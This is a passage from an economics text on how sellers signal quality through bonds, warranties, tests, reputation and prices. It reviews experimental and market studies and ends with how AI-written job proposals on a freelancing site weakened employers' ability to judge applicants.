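The size of the bond depends on how much more often the less capable seller fails. If that seller's work succeeded 80% of the time, the bond would have to be 300. A capable seller would then expect to forfeit 30 and earn 10, no more than in the pool.

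Someone also has to establish that the work failed. In this example, the money goes to a charity so that the buyer gains nothing by calling good work a failure.

### When the seller can't pay

A seller who promises to forfeit 150 but owns 100 can lose only 100. Imitation then costs 0.4 × 100 = 40, which is less than the 60 it could bring in, so some less capable sellers imitate. As with the certificate, their number adjusts until the gain from imitation equals its cost. The price with the bond is then 80, so the buyer's posterior is two thirds and half of the less capable sellers imitate.

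| Most a seller can lose | Less capable sellers who imitate | Buyer's posterior | Price with bond | Capable seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | All | 0.5 | 70 | 2.5 |
| 100 | Half | 0.67 | 80 | 10 |
| 125 | One in five | 0.83 | 90 | 17.5 |
| 150 | None | 1 | 100 | 25 |

If sellers can pay at most 100 in penalties, a capable seller earns no more than in the pool, because the extra 10 in price only covers what it expects to forfeit. Writing a penalty of 10,000 into the contract wouldn't change this, since the seller still couldn't pay more than 100.

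When penalties are limited, it can make sense for a buyer to pool sellers on purpose. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, analyzed a funder that learns the winner's true worth after awarding a grant and can take back only part of the money. If it can recover 40%, a weak applicant who lies and wins keeps 60%, so weak applicants will tell the truth only if doing so gives them at least 60% of a strong applicant's chance of winning. When there are many applicants, the funder's best rule is to shortlist everyone who claims to be above some threshold, add 60% of the rest, and draw the winner at random. If half of the applicants are above the threshold, one of them wins 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% in a plain lottery.

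Like tougher liability rules, a higher penalty for poor work can favor fragile, inefficient firms. It can also reduce the winner's effort. *Pay for Performance in Procurement* (Ganuza, Gómez and Hanazono, 2023) gives an example with two firms (figures multiplied by 100 here). A solvent firm can do the job at no cost, while a penniless one has a cost of 64. Both can reduce the risk of failure by making more effort. With a penalty of 80, the solvent firm spends 16 on effort and fails 60% of the time. Its expected penalty is 48, so the lowest bid it can afford is 64. If the penalty rises any further, the penniless firm can underbid it. The penniless firm then makes almost no effort and nearly always fails.

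Ganuza and colleagues also proved that bonuses for good work select the same winner as penalties for bad work, as long as the difference in pay between good and bad work is the same and firms don't have to finance the job from their own money. They suggest that this selection problem may be one reason penalties in public contracts are small. They cite an estimate by Lewis and Bajari that delays to highway work in California cost the public $1.75 million a day, while the contractor's penalty was $40,000 a day.

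### Borrowing someone else's solvency

A richer third party can guarantee the work of a seller that owns little. In a performance bond, a specialized company called a surety promises to help finish the work or pay the buyer up to the amount of the bond if the contractor fails. A US federal purchasing rule, *28.102-1 General*, requires performance bonds for federal construction contracts above $150,000, with some exceptions.

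In the earlier building example, a firm that owned 10 could bid 70 for a job with an expected cost of 90, because it would walk away if the ground were soft. A surety that knows this will charge the firm a premium that covers the surety's expected loss. The firm and the surety together bear the full expected cost of 90, so the firm can no longer bid below 90 without expecting to lose money. If the surety couldn't tell firms apart and charged them all the same premium, the firm that owned 10 could still underbid the others. A bonded bid is therefore evidence of solvency only if the surety assesses contractors well.

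Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk (2003), in *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts*, found that sureties reduce and sometimes eliminate the problem of fragile low bidders, but that the US practice of requiring a bond for the full contract price can be excessive. In the building example, a contractor paid 90 can lose at most 30 by finishing the job, so a bond for a third of the price would be enough. *Bonds on Big Projects Often Fall Short of Full Contract Value*, an article in the construction magazine ENR, reports that bonds for very large projects have become so expensive that they exclude potential bidders. Some states have responded by accepting bonds for only a quarter or a third of the cost, although this backfired on Indiana's I-69 highway project.

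### Warranties

A warranty pays the buyer when the work fails, so the buyer will pay more for work with one. The values in the two-seller example fit the success rates above if successful work is worth 120 and a failure costs the buyer 80, perhaps because a leaking roof damages the house. Capable work is then worth 0.9 × 120 − 0.1 × 80 = 100 on average, and less capable work is worth 40.

Suppose a seller offers a warranty of W. A buyer who thinks the seller is capable expects to collect 0.1W and will pay 100 + 0.1W. A capable seller recovers its expected payouts through the price and earns the full 40. An imitator would receive the same price but pay out 0.4W on average, so it would earn 80 − 0.3W. If W is at least 200, this is no more than the 20 it earns honestly. The warranty has to be larger than the bond, but it costs a capable seller nothing on average.

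A warranty of exactly 200 covers the whole difference between success and failure. The buyer ends up with 120 either way, so it can pay 120 without knowing the seller's type. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that for this reason even a monopolist selling to strangers will offer full cover. Suppose it offers a warranty of 100 instead:

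1. A buyer who thought the seller was capable would pay at most 110.
2. A capable seller would then earn at most 110 − 10 − 60 = 40, which it could also earn with full cover. It would earn less if the buyer disliked risk and wanted a discount for bearing some.
3. A less capable seller would earn up to 110 − 40 − 20 = 50, compared with 20 under full cover.
4. The buyer should conclude that a seller offering partial cover is less capable, and pay no more than 80.

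In this equilibrium both types of seller offer the same full warranty, so the warranty doesn't reveal the seller's type. It still protects the buyer, whichever type the seller is.

Grossman's argument requires a failure that both sides can verify. It is hard to describe how well a manufacturer built a car, but easy to see whether the car breaks down. The buyer must also have no influence on the failure. Suppose a roof leak costs a homeowner 200, and cleaning the gutters costs 5 and makes a leak ten percentage points less likely. Cleaning is worth doing because it saves 20 on average. But if a warranty covers the full loss, the homeowner saves nothing by cleaning and has no reason to do it. If the warranty pays only 100, the homeowner still cleans the gutters, because doing so saves 10 on average.

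A capable seller may therefore have a good reason to offer only partial cover. Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, explained why warranties are often incomplete, using a model in which both buyer and seller affect how the product performs. Lutz (1989), in *Warranties as Signals under Consumer Moral Hazard*, showed that a low warranty and a low price can even signal high quality when customers choose how well to maintain a product.

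### Pay that depends on results

A contract can produce the same payments as the full warranty by having the buyer pay 120 if the work succeeds and the seller pay 80 if it fails. More often, a seller who fails just goes unpaid, and in the two-seller example this isn't enough to separate the types.

Suppose every seller works for a fee payable only on success. With equal numbers of each type, the work succeeds 75% of the time and is worth 70 on average, so buyers will pay a fee of about 93. A less capable seller expects to receive 56, which is more than the 40 it would get by admitting its type, so it offers the same terms as a capable one and the buyer learns nothing from the offer. But a capable seller expects to receive 84, for a profit of 24 compared with 10 in the ordinary pool, because the buyer now pays less often for bad work.

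Success fees can reveal more if the seller has a good alternative. Grossman mentions a lawyer who asks for $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. If the lawyer could have charged a flat $7,500 for the same case, these terms would pay more on average only if the chance of winning were above 72%. A client who knows about the alternative can infer that the lawyer is confident, provided the lawyer doesn't mind the risk and both agree on what counts as a win.

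### Tests that make mistakes

A buyer can also test a seller before the job. Suppose that 90% of capable sellers and 30% of less capable ones pass a free trial task. The likelihood ratio is then 3 for a pass and 1/7 for a failure, so a pass triples the odds that the seller is capable and a failure divides them by seven.

When sellers can lose at most 100, a price backed by a bond has a likelihood ratio of 2. If, within each type, sellers who post the bond are no more likely to pass the test than those who don't, the buyer can multiply the bond's likelihood ratio by the test's. If the buyer starts from even odds, the probability that a bonded seller is capable is 86% after a pass and 22% after a failure.

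These figures will change once buyers base the price on the task result. Imitators usually fail the task and receive a lower price, so fewer sellers imitate. In the new equilibrium, about one in eight less capable sellers posts the bond, down from half. A bonded seller who passes then has a 96% probability of being capable, and capable sellers earn about 25, up from 10.

Multiplying the ratios gives the wrong answer if the price and the test depend on the same thing. Suppose again that half of the less capable sellers post the bond, but that this half includes all the less capable sellers who can pass the test. Three in five of the less capable sellers who post the bond will then pass, so the test's ratio among bonded sellers is only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The probability that a bonded seller who passes is capable is 75%, not 86%. The buyer needs to know how well the test separates sellers *who quote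 that price*, which may differ considerably from how well it separates sellers in general.

Repeated attempts also weaken a test. If sellers can take it three times and show only their best result, about 66% of the less capable ones can show a pass, assuming independent attempts. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5.

Buyers can also learn from a seller who shows no result. Grossman gives the example of a box of apples whose label doesn't state how many it contains. If the seller knows the number and can prove it for free, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said so. Likewise, a buyer who knows that a seller has taken a test can treat silence as a failure. Silence is weaker evidence of failure if the seller may never have taken the test.

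Testing everyone is expensive, and a penalty for false claims can reduce the number of tests. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, worked out how few checks are enough when people report their own competence. In the two-seller example, suppose the buyer tests some of the sellers who claim to be capable, after they have done the work, and the test makes no mistakes. A seller caught lying gets no payment and also pays a penalty. If the buyer tests a share q of claims, lying doesn't pay as long as

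q × (100 + penalty) ≥ 60

With no penalty, the buyer has to test 60% of claims. A penalty of 100 reduces this to 30%, and a penalty of 500 to 10%. Meir and colleagues proved that the buyer has to check everyone to pay each person exactly what they deserve if liars can lose only their reward and some people deserve nothing. The buyer can check fewer people by overpaying those who deserve the least, because they then have less to gain from lying.

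A more accurate test can also make up for a seller's limited assets. Suppose sellers forfeit the bond for failing the trial task rather than for failing the job. Less capable sellers fail the task 70% of the time, so a bond of 86 deters them, and a seller who owns 100 can afford it. Capable sellers expect to forfeit about 9 and earn 31.

### Repeat business as a bond

A seller with regular customers has something to lose even if it deposits no money. A less capable seller who passes for capable gains 60 on one job. If buyers find out and never hire it again, it loses the 20 it could have earned honestly on every later job. With an interest rate of r between jobs, those profits are worth 20/r today. If the probability of detection is d, the seller does better to be honest when

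60 ≤ d × 20/r

In general, the one-time gain must be no larger than the discounted future profit multiplied by the chance of losing it. If detection is certain, this condition holds for interest rates up to 33% per job. If buyers find out only when the work fails, d is 0.4, so the future profits must be worth at least 150, and the condition holds only for rates up to about 13%. The 150 is the same as the bond because the seller now forfeits its good name instead.

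Unlike a warranty, repeat business doesn't require anyone to prove a failure in court. Klein and Leffler thought it most useful for qualities such as the taste of a hamburger, which customers can judge but a contract can't easily define. Public buyers can use the same idea. Albano, Cesi and Iozzi (2025), in *To discriminate or not to discriminate*, compared two ways to punish a supplier for poor work that the buyer can see but not prove. The buyer can handicap that supplier's future bids, or lower the maximum price for every supplier. Keeping the maximum low from the start saves money, but it lowers quality and creates a risk that no supplier can afford to do the job. The handicap is better when the project and its quality are worth a lot to the buyer.

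Dropping a seller after one failure also punishes capable sellers, who fail one time in ten. Ganuza and Gómez, in *Designing relational sanctions in buyer–supplier relationships*, found that the best arrangement punishes a supplier only as much as needed to preserve its incentives, and they give a reason for forgiveness. In the two-seller example, if interest is negligible, suspending a seller for eight jobs after each failure is enough to deter an imitator, which would average 19 per period instead of the 20 it could earn honestly. A capable seller would average 22, whereas permanent exclusion would end its business after ten jobs on average.

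But buyers might not punish a failure severely enough. Rasmusen and Perri note that in some models customers change their minds only slightly after a bad experience, so the incentive to maintain quality disappears. If less capable sellers are four times as likely to fail and buyers are 99% sure that a seller is capable, one failure lowers their confidence to 96% and the price by less than 2. If buyers had thought the seller equally likely to be either type, the price would have fallen from 70 to 52. So the seller with the best reputation may have the least to lose from a single failure.

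### When reputation fails

Klein and Leffler assumed that a cheat can't start again under a new name. If it can, it loses only the cost of establishing the new name, however valuable the old one was. A cheat that is always caught but can return for 10 gains 50 each time. Calveras and colleagues say that construction firms can easily close and reopen because they can subcontract everything. Paying newcomers only 40 for their first few jobs wouldn't deter a less capable seller, because it would still earn its usual 20 on each. A capable newcomer would lose 20 on each. A registration fee of 60 for every new name would work if cheats were always caught. An imitator would have to pay it after every job, but a capable seller would pay it once and recover it in two jobs.

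Slow detection lets a cheat collect the high price several times. In the version where sellers choose the quality of each job, the price needed to keep them honest was 60 + 40r. If customers take n sales to discover poor work, it becomes

P = 20 + 40(1 + r)ⁿ

At an interest rate of 10%, the price rises from 64 when customers find out after one sale to 84 when they find out after five, which is more than the 80 a buyer is willing to pay. Klein and Leffler likewise noted that the premium must be higher if customers forget or if new customers who know nothing keep arriving.

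A seller can also try to build a reputation by holding a revealing price for a while and then abandoning it. *Only Time Will Tell* (Starkov, 2022) analyzes sellers who can change their price at any time. A single price proves little, but a price that persists can be informative, because the weakest type sometimes gives up and reveals itself. If a less capable seller has an 80% chance of keeping up the imitation each month, and a capable seller always holds the price, a price that lasts ten months gives a likelihood ratio of about 9 in favor of the capable seller. Buyers never become certain, and if there are several types, they can only tell the weakest from the rest.

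This assumes that a seller's type never changes. A roofing firm may lose its best workers but keep its name. If a capable firm has a one-in-ten chance of becoming less capable each year, a buyer who was certain five years ago that the firm was capable should now put the probability that it still is at 59%, unless the buyer has newer evidence.

If detection is certain and interest is negligible, a less capable seller that plans to leave the market will imitate when it expects fewer than three more jobs. Buyers who don't know about the plan may keep trusting its price. A seller with no definite plan to leave also gains by imitating if its chance of closing before the next job is more than one in four, because its future profits are then worth less than the 60 it can gain now. An owner who hopes to sell the firm has more reason to stay honest until the end, because a firm with a good name sells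 for more.

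## What experiments and market data show

These models are hard to test because researchers, like buyers, usually can't observe a seller's type. Experimenters can assign types in a laboratory, but field researchers have to infer them from what people do later, such as which offers they accept or whether they repay a loan.

### Sellers with assigned types

In *Product Quality Signaling in Experimental Markets*, Plott and Miller (1985) ran eleven laboratory markets for products of two grades, "regular" and "super". The experimenters assigned the grades. Buyers valued supers more but couldn't see the grade before they bought. Sellers could pay to add units of quality, which buyers could see and also valued for their own sake.

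Sellers signalled in most of the markets, and some markets came close to the most efficient signalling equilibrium, where sellers of supers add only what they need to set themselves apart. But behavior varied considerably across markets. This variation fits poorly with the intuitive criterion, which always selects the least costly separation in a market with two types.

### Which equilibrium people reach

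Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt tested the criterion more directly. Their first experiments, published in 1992, used five games based on Spence's job market. In *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games* (Brandts and Holt, 1993), one type of game had two equilibria, only one of which passed the dominance test behind the intuitive criterion. They then changed the payoffs without removing either equilibrium. Although these changes shouldn't have mattered, participants adjusted their behavior along different paths, and some payoffs made the equilibrium that failed the test more common.

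Their explanation was that people form beliefs from what they see early on. In the certificate market with k at 48, suppose some less capable sellers experiment at the start by hiring stand-ins for the test, while capable sellers ignore it. Buyers find that certified work is usually poor, so they pay about 40 for it. Capable sellers then have no reason to take the test, and the market settles in the pool at 70, which the intuitive criterion rules out. If capable sellers had experimented first, buyers would have learned to value the certificate and the pool would have broken down. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* fitted a model of this belief formation to experimental data and found that it captured the direction in which people switched strategies but not the speed.

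Other experiments fit the theory better. *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* used a series of games, each comparing a stricter test for equilibria with the next weaker one. Participants tended to choose the equilibrium that passed the stricter test, up to the test called divinity, although one game produced an anomaly.

*Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* suggests when the theory is likely to fail. Firms in this experiment knew more about their own value than investors did, and could burn money as a signal. The dominance test often predicted badly when another equilibrium was better for everyone. The outcome seemed to depend on how much a valuable firm could earn if it deviated and investors believed its signal. Investors based their bids mainly on what they had learned from firms' earlier choices.

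If the same holds for the two-seller example, the pool in which 99% of sellers are capable should be fairly stable, because a capable seller gains only 0.1 by leaving it. The pool at 70 is less stable when k is 48, because a capable seller could raise its earnings from 10 to 40.

### When some sellers don't know what they have

The seller of an old book may not know that it is a rare first edition. *Price Signaling and Bargain Hunting in Markets with Partially Informed Populations* (Schneider and Stephenson, 2019) reports an experiment on markets in which some sellers and some buyers know an item's quality and others don't. Each of the ten sessions had 12 buyers, 12 sellers and 100 periods. Sellers posted prices, and buyers set the most they would pay.

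In the first treatment, seven in eight items were poor. A poor item was worth 3 to its seller and 6 to a buyer, and a good item was worth 6 to its seller and 12 to a buyer. Half the items belonged to sellers who knew the quality, and informed buyers received seven eighths of the offers.

A seller who doesn't know the item's quality earns more on average here by charging a low price. At 6, every buyer accepts, and since the average item is worth 3.375 to the seller, the expected profit is about 2.6. At 10, the seller can sell only to an uninformed buyer, or to an informed one if the item is good. A sale then happens less than one time in four, and the expected profit is about 1.3. In equilibrium, only sellers who know that their item is good charge a high price, so an uninformed buyer can trust that a high-priced item is good. Informed buyers can also buy good items at the low price from sellers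 who don't know the quality.

The second treatment reversed this. Half of the items were good, and half of the offers went to informed buyers. Bad items were worth 2 to sellers and good items were worth 8, and buyers valued each at one and a half times as much. An uninformed seller who charged 3 would lose 2 on the average item, and would do better by charging a high price and selling only good items to informed buyers. Because uninformed sellers also charge the high price, it is weaker evidence of quality. An item offered at that price is good two times in three and worth 9 to a buyer on average, so an uninformed buyer should refuse to pay more than 9.

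The table compares the results with the equilibrium that each treatment was meant to produce.

| | First treatment, predicted | First treatment, observed | Second treatment, predicted | Second treatment, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a good item from an informed seller | 6 to 12 | 10.10 | 9 to 12 | 10.08 |
| Price of a poor item from an informed seller | 3 to 6 | 5.69 | 2 to 3 | 5.88 |
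| Share of items sold | 100% | 75% | 50% | 26% |
| Share of uninformed sellers offering bargains | 100% | 48% | 0% | 17% |

Sellers pooled as predicted. In the first treatment, uninformed sellers' prices differed on average by 0.74 from those of informed sellers with poor items. In the second, they differed on average by 0.62 from those of informed sellers with good items. Prices were also informative in both treatments.

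But trade was well below the predicted level. In the second treatment, informed sellers with poor items asked nearly twice what those items were worth to any buyer, so they could sell only to buyers who didn't know the items were poor. A learning model in which people keep adjusting to one another's latest choices did predict prices above the equilibrium range. The shortfall in bargains is less serious than it looks, because Schneider and Stephenson counted a price as a bargain only if it was below the seller's own value for a good item. In the first treatment that value was 6, which was also the most anyone would pay for a poor item, so if a seller aimed for 6 and slightly overshot, the price didn't count.

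Both treatments had similar rates of trade in the first period, and the share of uninformed sellers offering bargains swung widely for about fifty periods before the treatments differed consistently. The screen also showed participants what other choices would have earned in the previous period, which is help that few real sellers get.

### Round prices on eBay

On eBay, a seller can post an asking price and invite buyers to offer less. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found that sellers who ask for a round $100, rather than $97 or $103, signal that they will accept less. The signal costs nothing, because a seller can always choose a nearby number instead.

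Free claims can't separate sellers who all want only the highest payment, but eBay sellers also care about whether they sell and how soon. Backus and colleagues examined 10.5 million listings of collectibles, such as coins and stamps, with asking prices between $50 and $550. Listings priced at $100 drew first offers and final prices about $5 lower than listings at nearby prices. They also received their first offer 11 days sooner, sold 14 days sooner, and had a chance of selling within 60 days about 5 percentage points above the typical 20%. Across all multiples of $100, offers were 8% to 12% lower and a sale was 15% to 25% more likely.

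A rough calculation shows why sellers would choose differently. Suppose a precise price near $100 gives a 20% chance of selling for $82, and a round price gives a 25% chance of selling for $77.

| What the item is worth to the seller if it doesn't sell | Expected gain, precise price | Expected gain, round price |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $10.40 | $11.75 |
| $57 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $70 | $2.40 | $1.75 |

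Sellers who are eager to sell do better with the round price, and those who wouldn't mind keeping the item do better with the precise one. As in the earlier result about costs, the seller who values the item more sells less often and at a higher price.

Backus and colleagues argue that, besides such a trade-off, evidence for a separating equilibrium should show that sellers differ and that buyers believe they do. When buyers offered the same fraction of the asking price, sellers with round prices were more likely to accept, and those who made a counter-offer asked for less. On the buyers' side, listings at $100 appeared in fewer searches than listings at nearby prices but drew about 0.7 more views a day, where the average for all listings was about 2. People who bought at $100, $200 or $300 were also more likely to haggle than to pay the full price, though there was no clear difference at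 $400 or $500.

Backus and colleagues tested a simpler explanation for the low offers, that items with round prices are worse in ways buyers can see in the photographs but researchers can't see in the data. They used British listings that also appeared on eBay's American site, where prices were converted into dollars. British and American buyers could see the same item, but a price of £100 was almost never a round number in dollars. If poor quality explained the low offers, both groups should have reduced their offers equally. Instead, British buyers reduced theirs by about £2 more at £100, and by £15 to £19 more at £500.

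These effects are smaller than those in the main data, so quality may explain some of the original gap. But Americans could see the price in pounds once they opened a listing, so the comparison probably understates the effect of the round number.

Round prices might instead come from careless sellers, whom buyers exploit. Backus and colleagues reply that experienced sellers also use round prices, and that buyers demand even larger discounts from these sellers. They also found that an asking price of $99.99 works much like $100, which suggests a convention rather than a reaction to roundness itself. But sellers use round prices less as they gain experience, as one would expect if some of the early ones were mistakes. The data also don't show that each seller chose the right side of the trade-off. Backus and colleagues tried to calculate how impatient a seller must be to prefer a round price,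 but the answer depended too heavily on their assumptions to support any conclusion.

The evidence from house sales is weaker. In data on 35,808 sales in Illinois, homes listed at multiples of $50,000 sold for 0.15% (about $600) less than other homes handled by the same agent. The difference wasn't statistically significant without comparing homes handled by the same agent. The data also left out unsold homes, so they couldn't show whether sellers gained anything in return for the lower price.

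A buyer can learn from a round price how far the seller might come down, but not how good the item is.

### Borrowers who name their highest rate

Borrowers on Prosper, an American website where individuals lend to one another, faced a similar trade-off in 2008. Each borrower posted the highest interest rate they would pay, and lenders bid to supply small parts of the loan, most often $50. The borrower got nothing unless the bids covered the whole amount. If they did, all the winning lenders received the same rate, which could be well below the borrower's maximum.

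Kawai, Onishi and Uetake (2022), in *Signaling in Online Credit Markets*, analyzed the ceiling, the highest interest rate a borrower will accept, as a signal of creditworthiness. A borrower who could get a bank loan instead can risk a low ceiling, while one with no alternative needs a high ceiling to be sure of attracting lenders. If the borrowers with alternatives also tend to be the ones who repay, a low ceiling signals that a borrower is more likely to repay.

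Kawai and colleagues had data on 35,241 loan requests, 5,571 of them funded, and on whether the borrowers repaid. They focused on the four best of Prosper's seven credit grades. Among otherwise similar requests, raising the ceiling by one percentage point increased the chance of funding by about 1.9 percentage points. (The paper's text gives 0.19, but its coefficients imply ten times as much.) A ceiling one point higher also increased the interest rate that lenders charged by nearly half a percentage point, even after accounting for the way a low ceiling mechanically keeps the rate down.

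Borrowers with high ceilings defaulted more often, but they also paid more interest, and higher payments can themselves cause defaults. The difference in defaults alone therefore wouldn't show that they were a different type. The Italian road contracts left a similar ambiguity. Prosper's auction makes it possible to separate the two explanations because borrowers with different ceilings could end up paying the same rate. At a given rate, each extra percentage point on the ceiling was associated with a default probability 0.41 percentage points higher. Of two similar borrowers paying 15%, one with a ceiling of 25% would be nearly 4 percentage points more likely to default than one with a ceiling of 16%.

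Lenders might still have been reacting to something else in the listing, such as the borrower's photograph or description. Kawai and colleagues therefore showed people real listings in an online experiment and randomly varied only the ceiling. On average, people rated borrowers as less creditworthy when the ceiling was higher.

Prosper advised borrowers to base the ceiling on the interest they would pay on their next best alternative. Borrowers who followed this advice would have revealed their alternatives without meaning to send a signal.

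Lenders may not have used the signal fully. At a given interest rate, each extra percentage point on the ceiling went with a return half a percentage point lower. If lenders had fully accounted for the ceiling, they would have demanded higher rates from borrowers with higher ceilings until the difference in returns disappeared. However, the data come from an unusual period, the financial crisis, and the average loan in the sample returned −4.6%.

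The signal also failed for some borrowers. In the third-worst grade, a higher ceiling didn't consistently improve the chance of funding, so the trade-off that supports separation didn't hold. In the worst grades, many borrowers set their ceiling at 36%, the legal maximum, which left lenders with little variation to learn from.

Kawai and colleagues estimated the value of the signal by simulating a model of the market with and without signalling. They found that hidden information destroyed as much as 34% of the possible gains from lending when borrowers pooled. Signalling restored up to 78% of that loss in some parts of the market but increased the loss in others, as the theory allows. These figures are less reliable than the evidence on defaults because the researchers assumed a separating equilibrium to infer borrowers' types.

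### Why prices may hardly track quality

A cruder test for signalling is whether better products cost more. *Melons as Lemons* (Bai 2023) found no price premium for better watermelons in Chinese retail markets, where sellers knew much more about quality than buyers did.

That is what one would expect from pooling, and the rest of the study suggests why sellers pooled. Bai randomly assigned some markets a cheap sticker label and others an expensive laser-cut label. Sellers with the laser label began to offer better melons and earned more from them, but the sticker didn't have the same effect. So the sellers could already supply better melons, and they did so once they had a costly way to mark them.

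Price and quality can also be weakly correlated in markets where prices do reveal quality. In the two repair-shop markets described earlier, the capable shop charged more than its competitor when good work cost more to do, and less when it cost less. The correlation between price and quality is 1 in the first market and −1 in the second. The average of the two is zero, although a customer who knew the trade could identify the better shop from its price every time.

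Uninformed sellers also weaken the correlation between price and quality. In the equilibrium of Schneider and Stephenson's first treatment, a high price proves that an item is good, but uninformed sellers sell good items at the low price, so the correlation is only about 0.68. If one seller in ten knew the quality instead of one in two, the correlation would be about 0.30, even though a high price would still prove that the item is good.

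The correlation between price and quality can also depend on a product's age. In Bagwell and Riordan's theory, the extra mark-up that signals quality shrinks as more customers become informed. If prices also vary for unrelated reasons, such as rent, this smaller price gap between good and poor products weakens the correlation. A survey of established products could therefore miss a signal that mattered when they were new.

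A strong correlation between price and quality doesn't prove signalling. If every customer could already see which repair shop was capable, that shop would still charge more in a market where good work costs more. Price and quality would be perfectly correlated, but customers would learn nothing from the price.

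## AI-written proposals and AI agents as sellers

On Freelancer.com, applicants for short remote jobs send employers a bid and a written proposal. Tailoring the proposal to the job used to take some effort, because the worker had to read the job post and respond to it. Since late 2022, language models have been able to write a tailored proposal in seconds, so workers can now imitate a careful applicant with almost no effort. In the certificate example, every less capable seller imitates once imitation costs 30 or less, and buyers then learn nothing.

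### Proposals before and after language models

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers posted just over half of them before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. To measure how well each proposal fitted its job, Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade it on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the details of the post, and four were about general quality, such as grammar. Tailoring counted double, but a proposal almost identical to another by the same worker scored zero for tailoring. Total scores ran from 0 to 18.

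| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Cut in the bid that helps as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None detectable |
| Cut in the bid that helps as much as a reputation one standard deviation higher | $27.96 | $46.24 |

Before language models, employers had good reason to value tailored proposals. Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker's opening the job post and applying, which averaged a minute and a half. The same worker tended to get a higher tailoring score when they spent longer, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with five stars. Once Galdin and Silbert accounted for effort and other visible differences between applicants, the link between tailoring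 scores and five-star jobs was much weaker. This suggests that tailoring mattered largely as a sign of effort.

Effort still predicted good work in 2024, but the proposal no longer revealed it. Proposals written with the website's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, scored 11.9 on average, and those that took longer scored lower. Scores also varied more than before, so employers could still tell proposals apart, but the differences no longer helped them predict who would do the job well. (Only hired workers have ratings, so the data can't show how rejected applicants would have done.)

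Galdin and Silbert estimated how this affects hiring by fitting a signalling model to the earlier data and simulating the same market without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to have slightly higher costs, so they were hired less often when competition shifted towards price.

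Employers in the simulation hired worse workers but paid about 5% less, and their gains changed by less than 1%, while workers' gains fell by 4%. Pooling in the two-seller example similarly takes money mainly from capable sellers and leaves the average buyer no worse off.

The simulation assumes that proposals become completely uninformative and that language models change nothing else, such as workers' productivity. It also relies on estimates of ability derived from workers' bids and effort through the model, not on direct measurements. Actual winning bids fell by about 5%, from $113 to $108, but the number of applicants per job doubled over the same period, which alone could explain the fall.

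Employers couldn't have made up for the loss by favoring higher bids, just as the buyer in a reverse auction couldn't. Galdin and Silbert note that when employers judge ability by the bids, the only pure-strategy equilibrium is one where everyone bids the same, unless the most able workers always have the lowest costs.

### Employers turn to past reviews

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) uses 5 million proposals from the same website to study the introduction of its writing tool. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The paper compares how outcomes changed for workers with and without access. It measures tailoring more simply, by how many keywords a proposal shared with the job post.

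Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations, and workers who had written the least tailored proposals improved the most. It also seemed to add 3.6 percentage points to the average 7% chance that an employer would contact the applicant. This estimate is only weakly significant, and the effect faded after two months, as one would expect if employers were learning to discount tailored proposals.

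Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and being contacted fell by 51%, although workers used the tool for only 17% of proposals. Some of the others may have used ChatGPT instead, but even a minority of imitators can make tailoring much less informative. Suppose that 20 in 100 capable workers and 5 in 100 less capable ones send tailored proposals, so the likelihood ratio is 4. If 17% of the remaining workers of each type then use the tool to tailor theirs, the ratio falls to about 1.6. With equal numbers of each type, the chance that the sender of a tailored proposal is capable drops from 80% to 61%.

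Employers relied more on past reviews instead. The correlation between review scores and being contacted rose by 5% in Cui and colleagues' data, and the last row of the table above shows a larger shift by 2024. Reviews are harder to fake than proposals, but newcomers don't have any, so a capable newcomer who could once have written a careful proposal now has fewer ways to stand out.

Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or in how often workers completed jobs. Most workers submitted the tool's drafts almost unedited. The same worker was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing, so employers may still have been able to see some of that effort.

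### When a bought signal can still separate

Whether a writing tool destroys a signal depends partly on the tool's price. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models a subscription tool that saves less able people more work than it saves able people. Less able people therefore find the tool worth its fee at a lower level of proposal quality than able people do. Above that level, they can improve a proposal with less effort than an able person writing by hand.

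In the two-seller example, suppose each unit of quality in a handwritten proposal costs the less capable seller 1 and the capable one 0.5. A subscription to the tool costs 8, and editing then costs the less capable seller 0.2 per unit and the capable one 0.18. Each seller uses whichever method is cheaper.

| Quality of the proposal | Less capable seller pays | Capable seller pays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
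| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 25 | 13 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 28 | 26 | 2 |
| 250 | 58 | 53 | 5 |

Suppose every seller sends a proposal of quality 10 and buyers pay 70. Without the tool, a capable seller could send a slightly better proposal, and a buyer who followed D1 would conclude that the seller was capable. With the tool, a less capable seller can make the same improvement for less, so the buyer would conclude that the seller was less capable. A capable seller's cost advantage exceeds its original 5 only at a quality above 250. Reaching that quality would cost the seller 48 more than it spends now, and being recognized as capable would bring in only 30 more, so the pooling equilibrium survives.

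Vaccari proved that a pool of this kind survives D1 exactly when less capable senders find the shared proposal worth sending and capable senders would have no net gain from standing out.

A more expensive tool can make proposals more informative. If the subscription cost 38.4, less capable sellers would start using the tool at a quality of 48, and a proposal of that quality would cost them 48. This would produce the same partial pooling as the certificate at k = 48, and a buyer who received such a proposal would be 80% sure the seller was capable.

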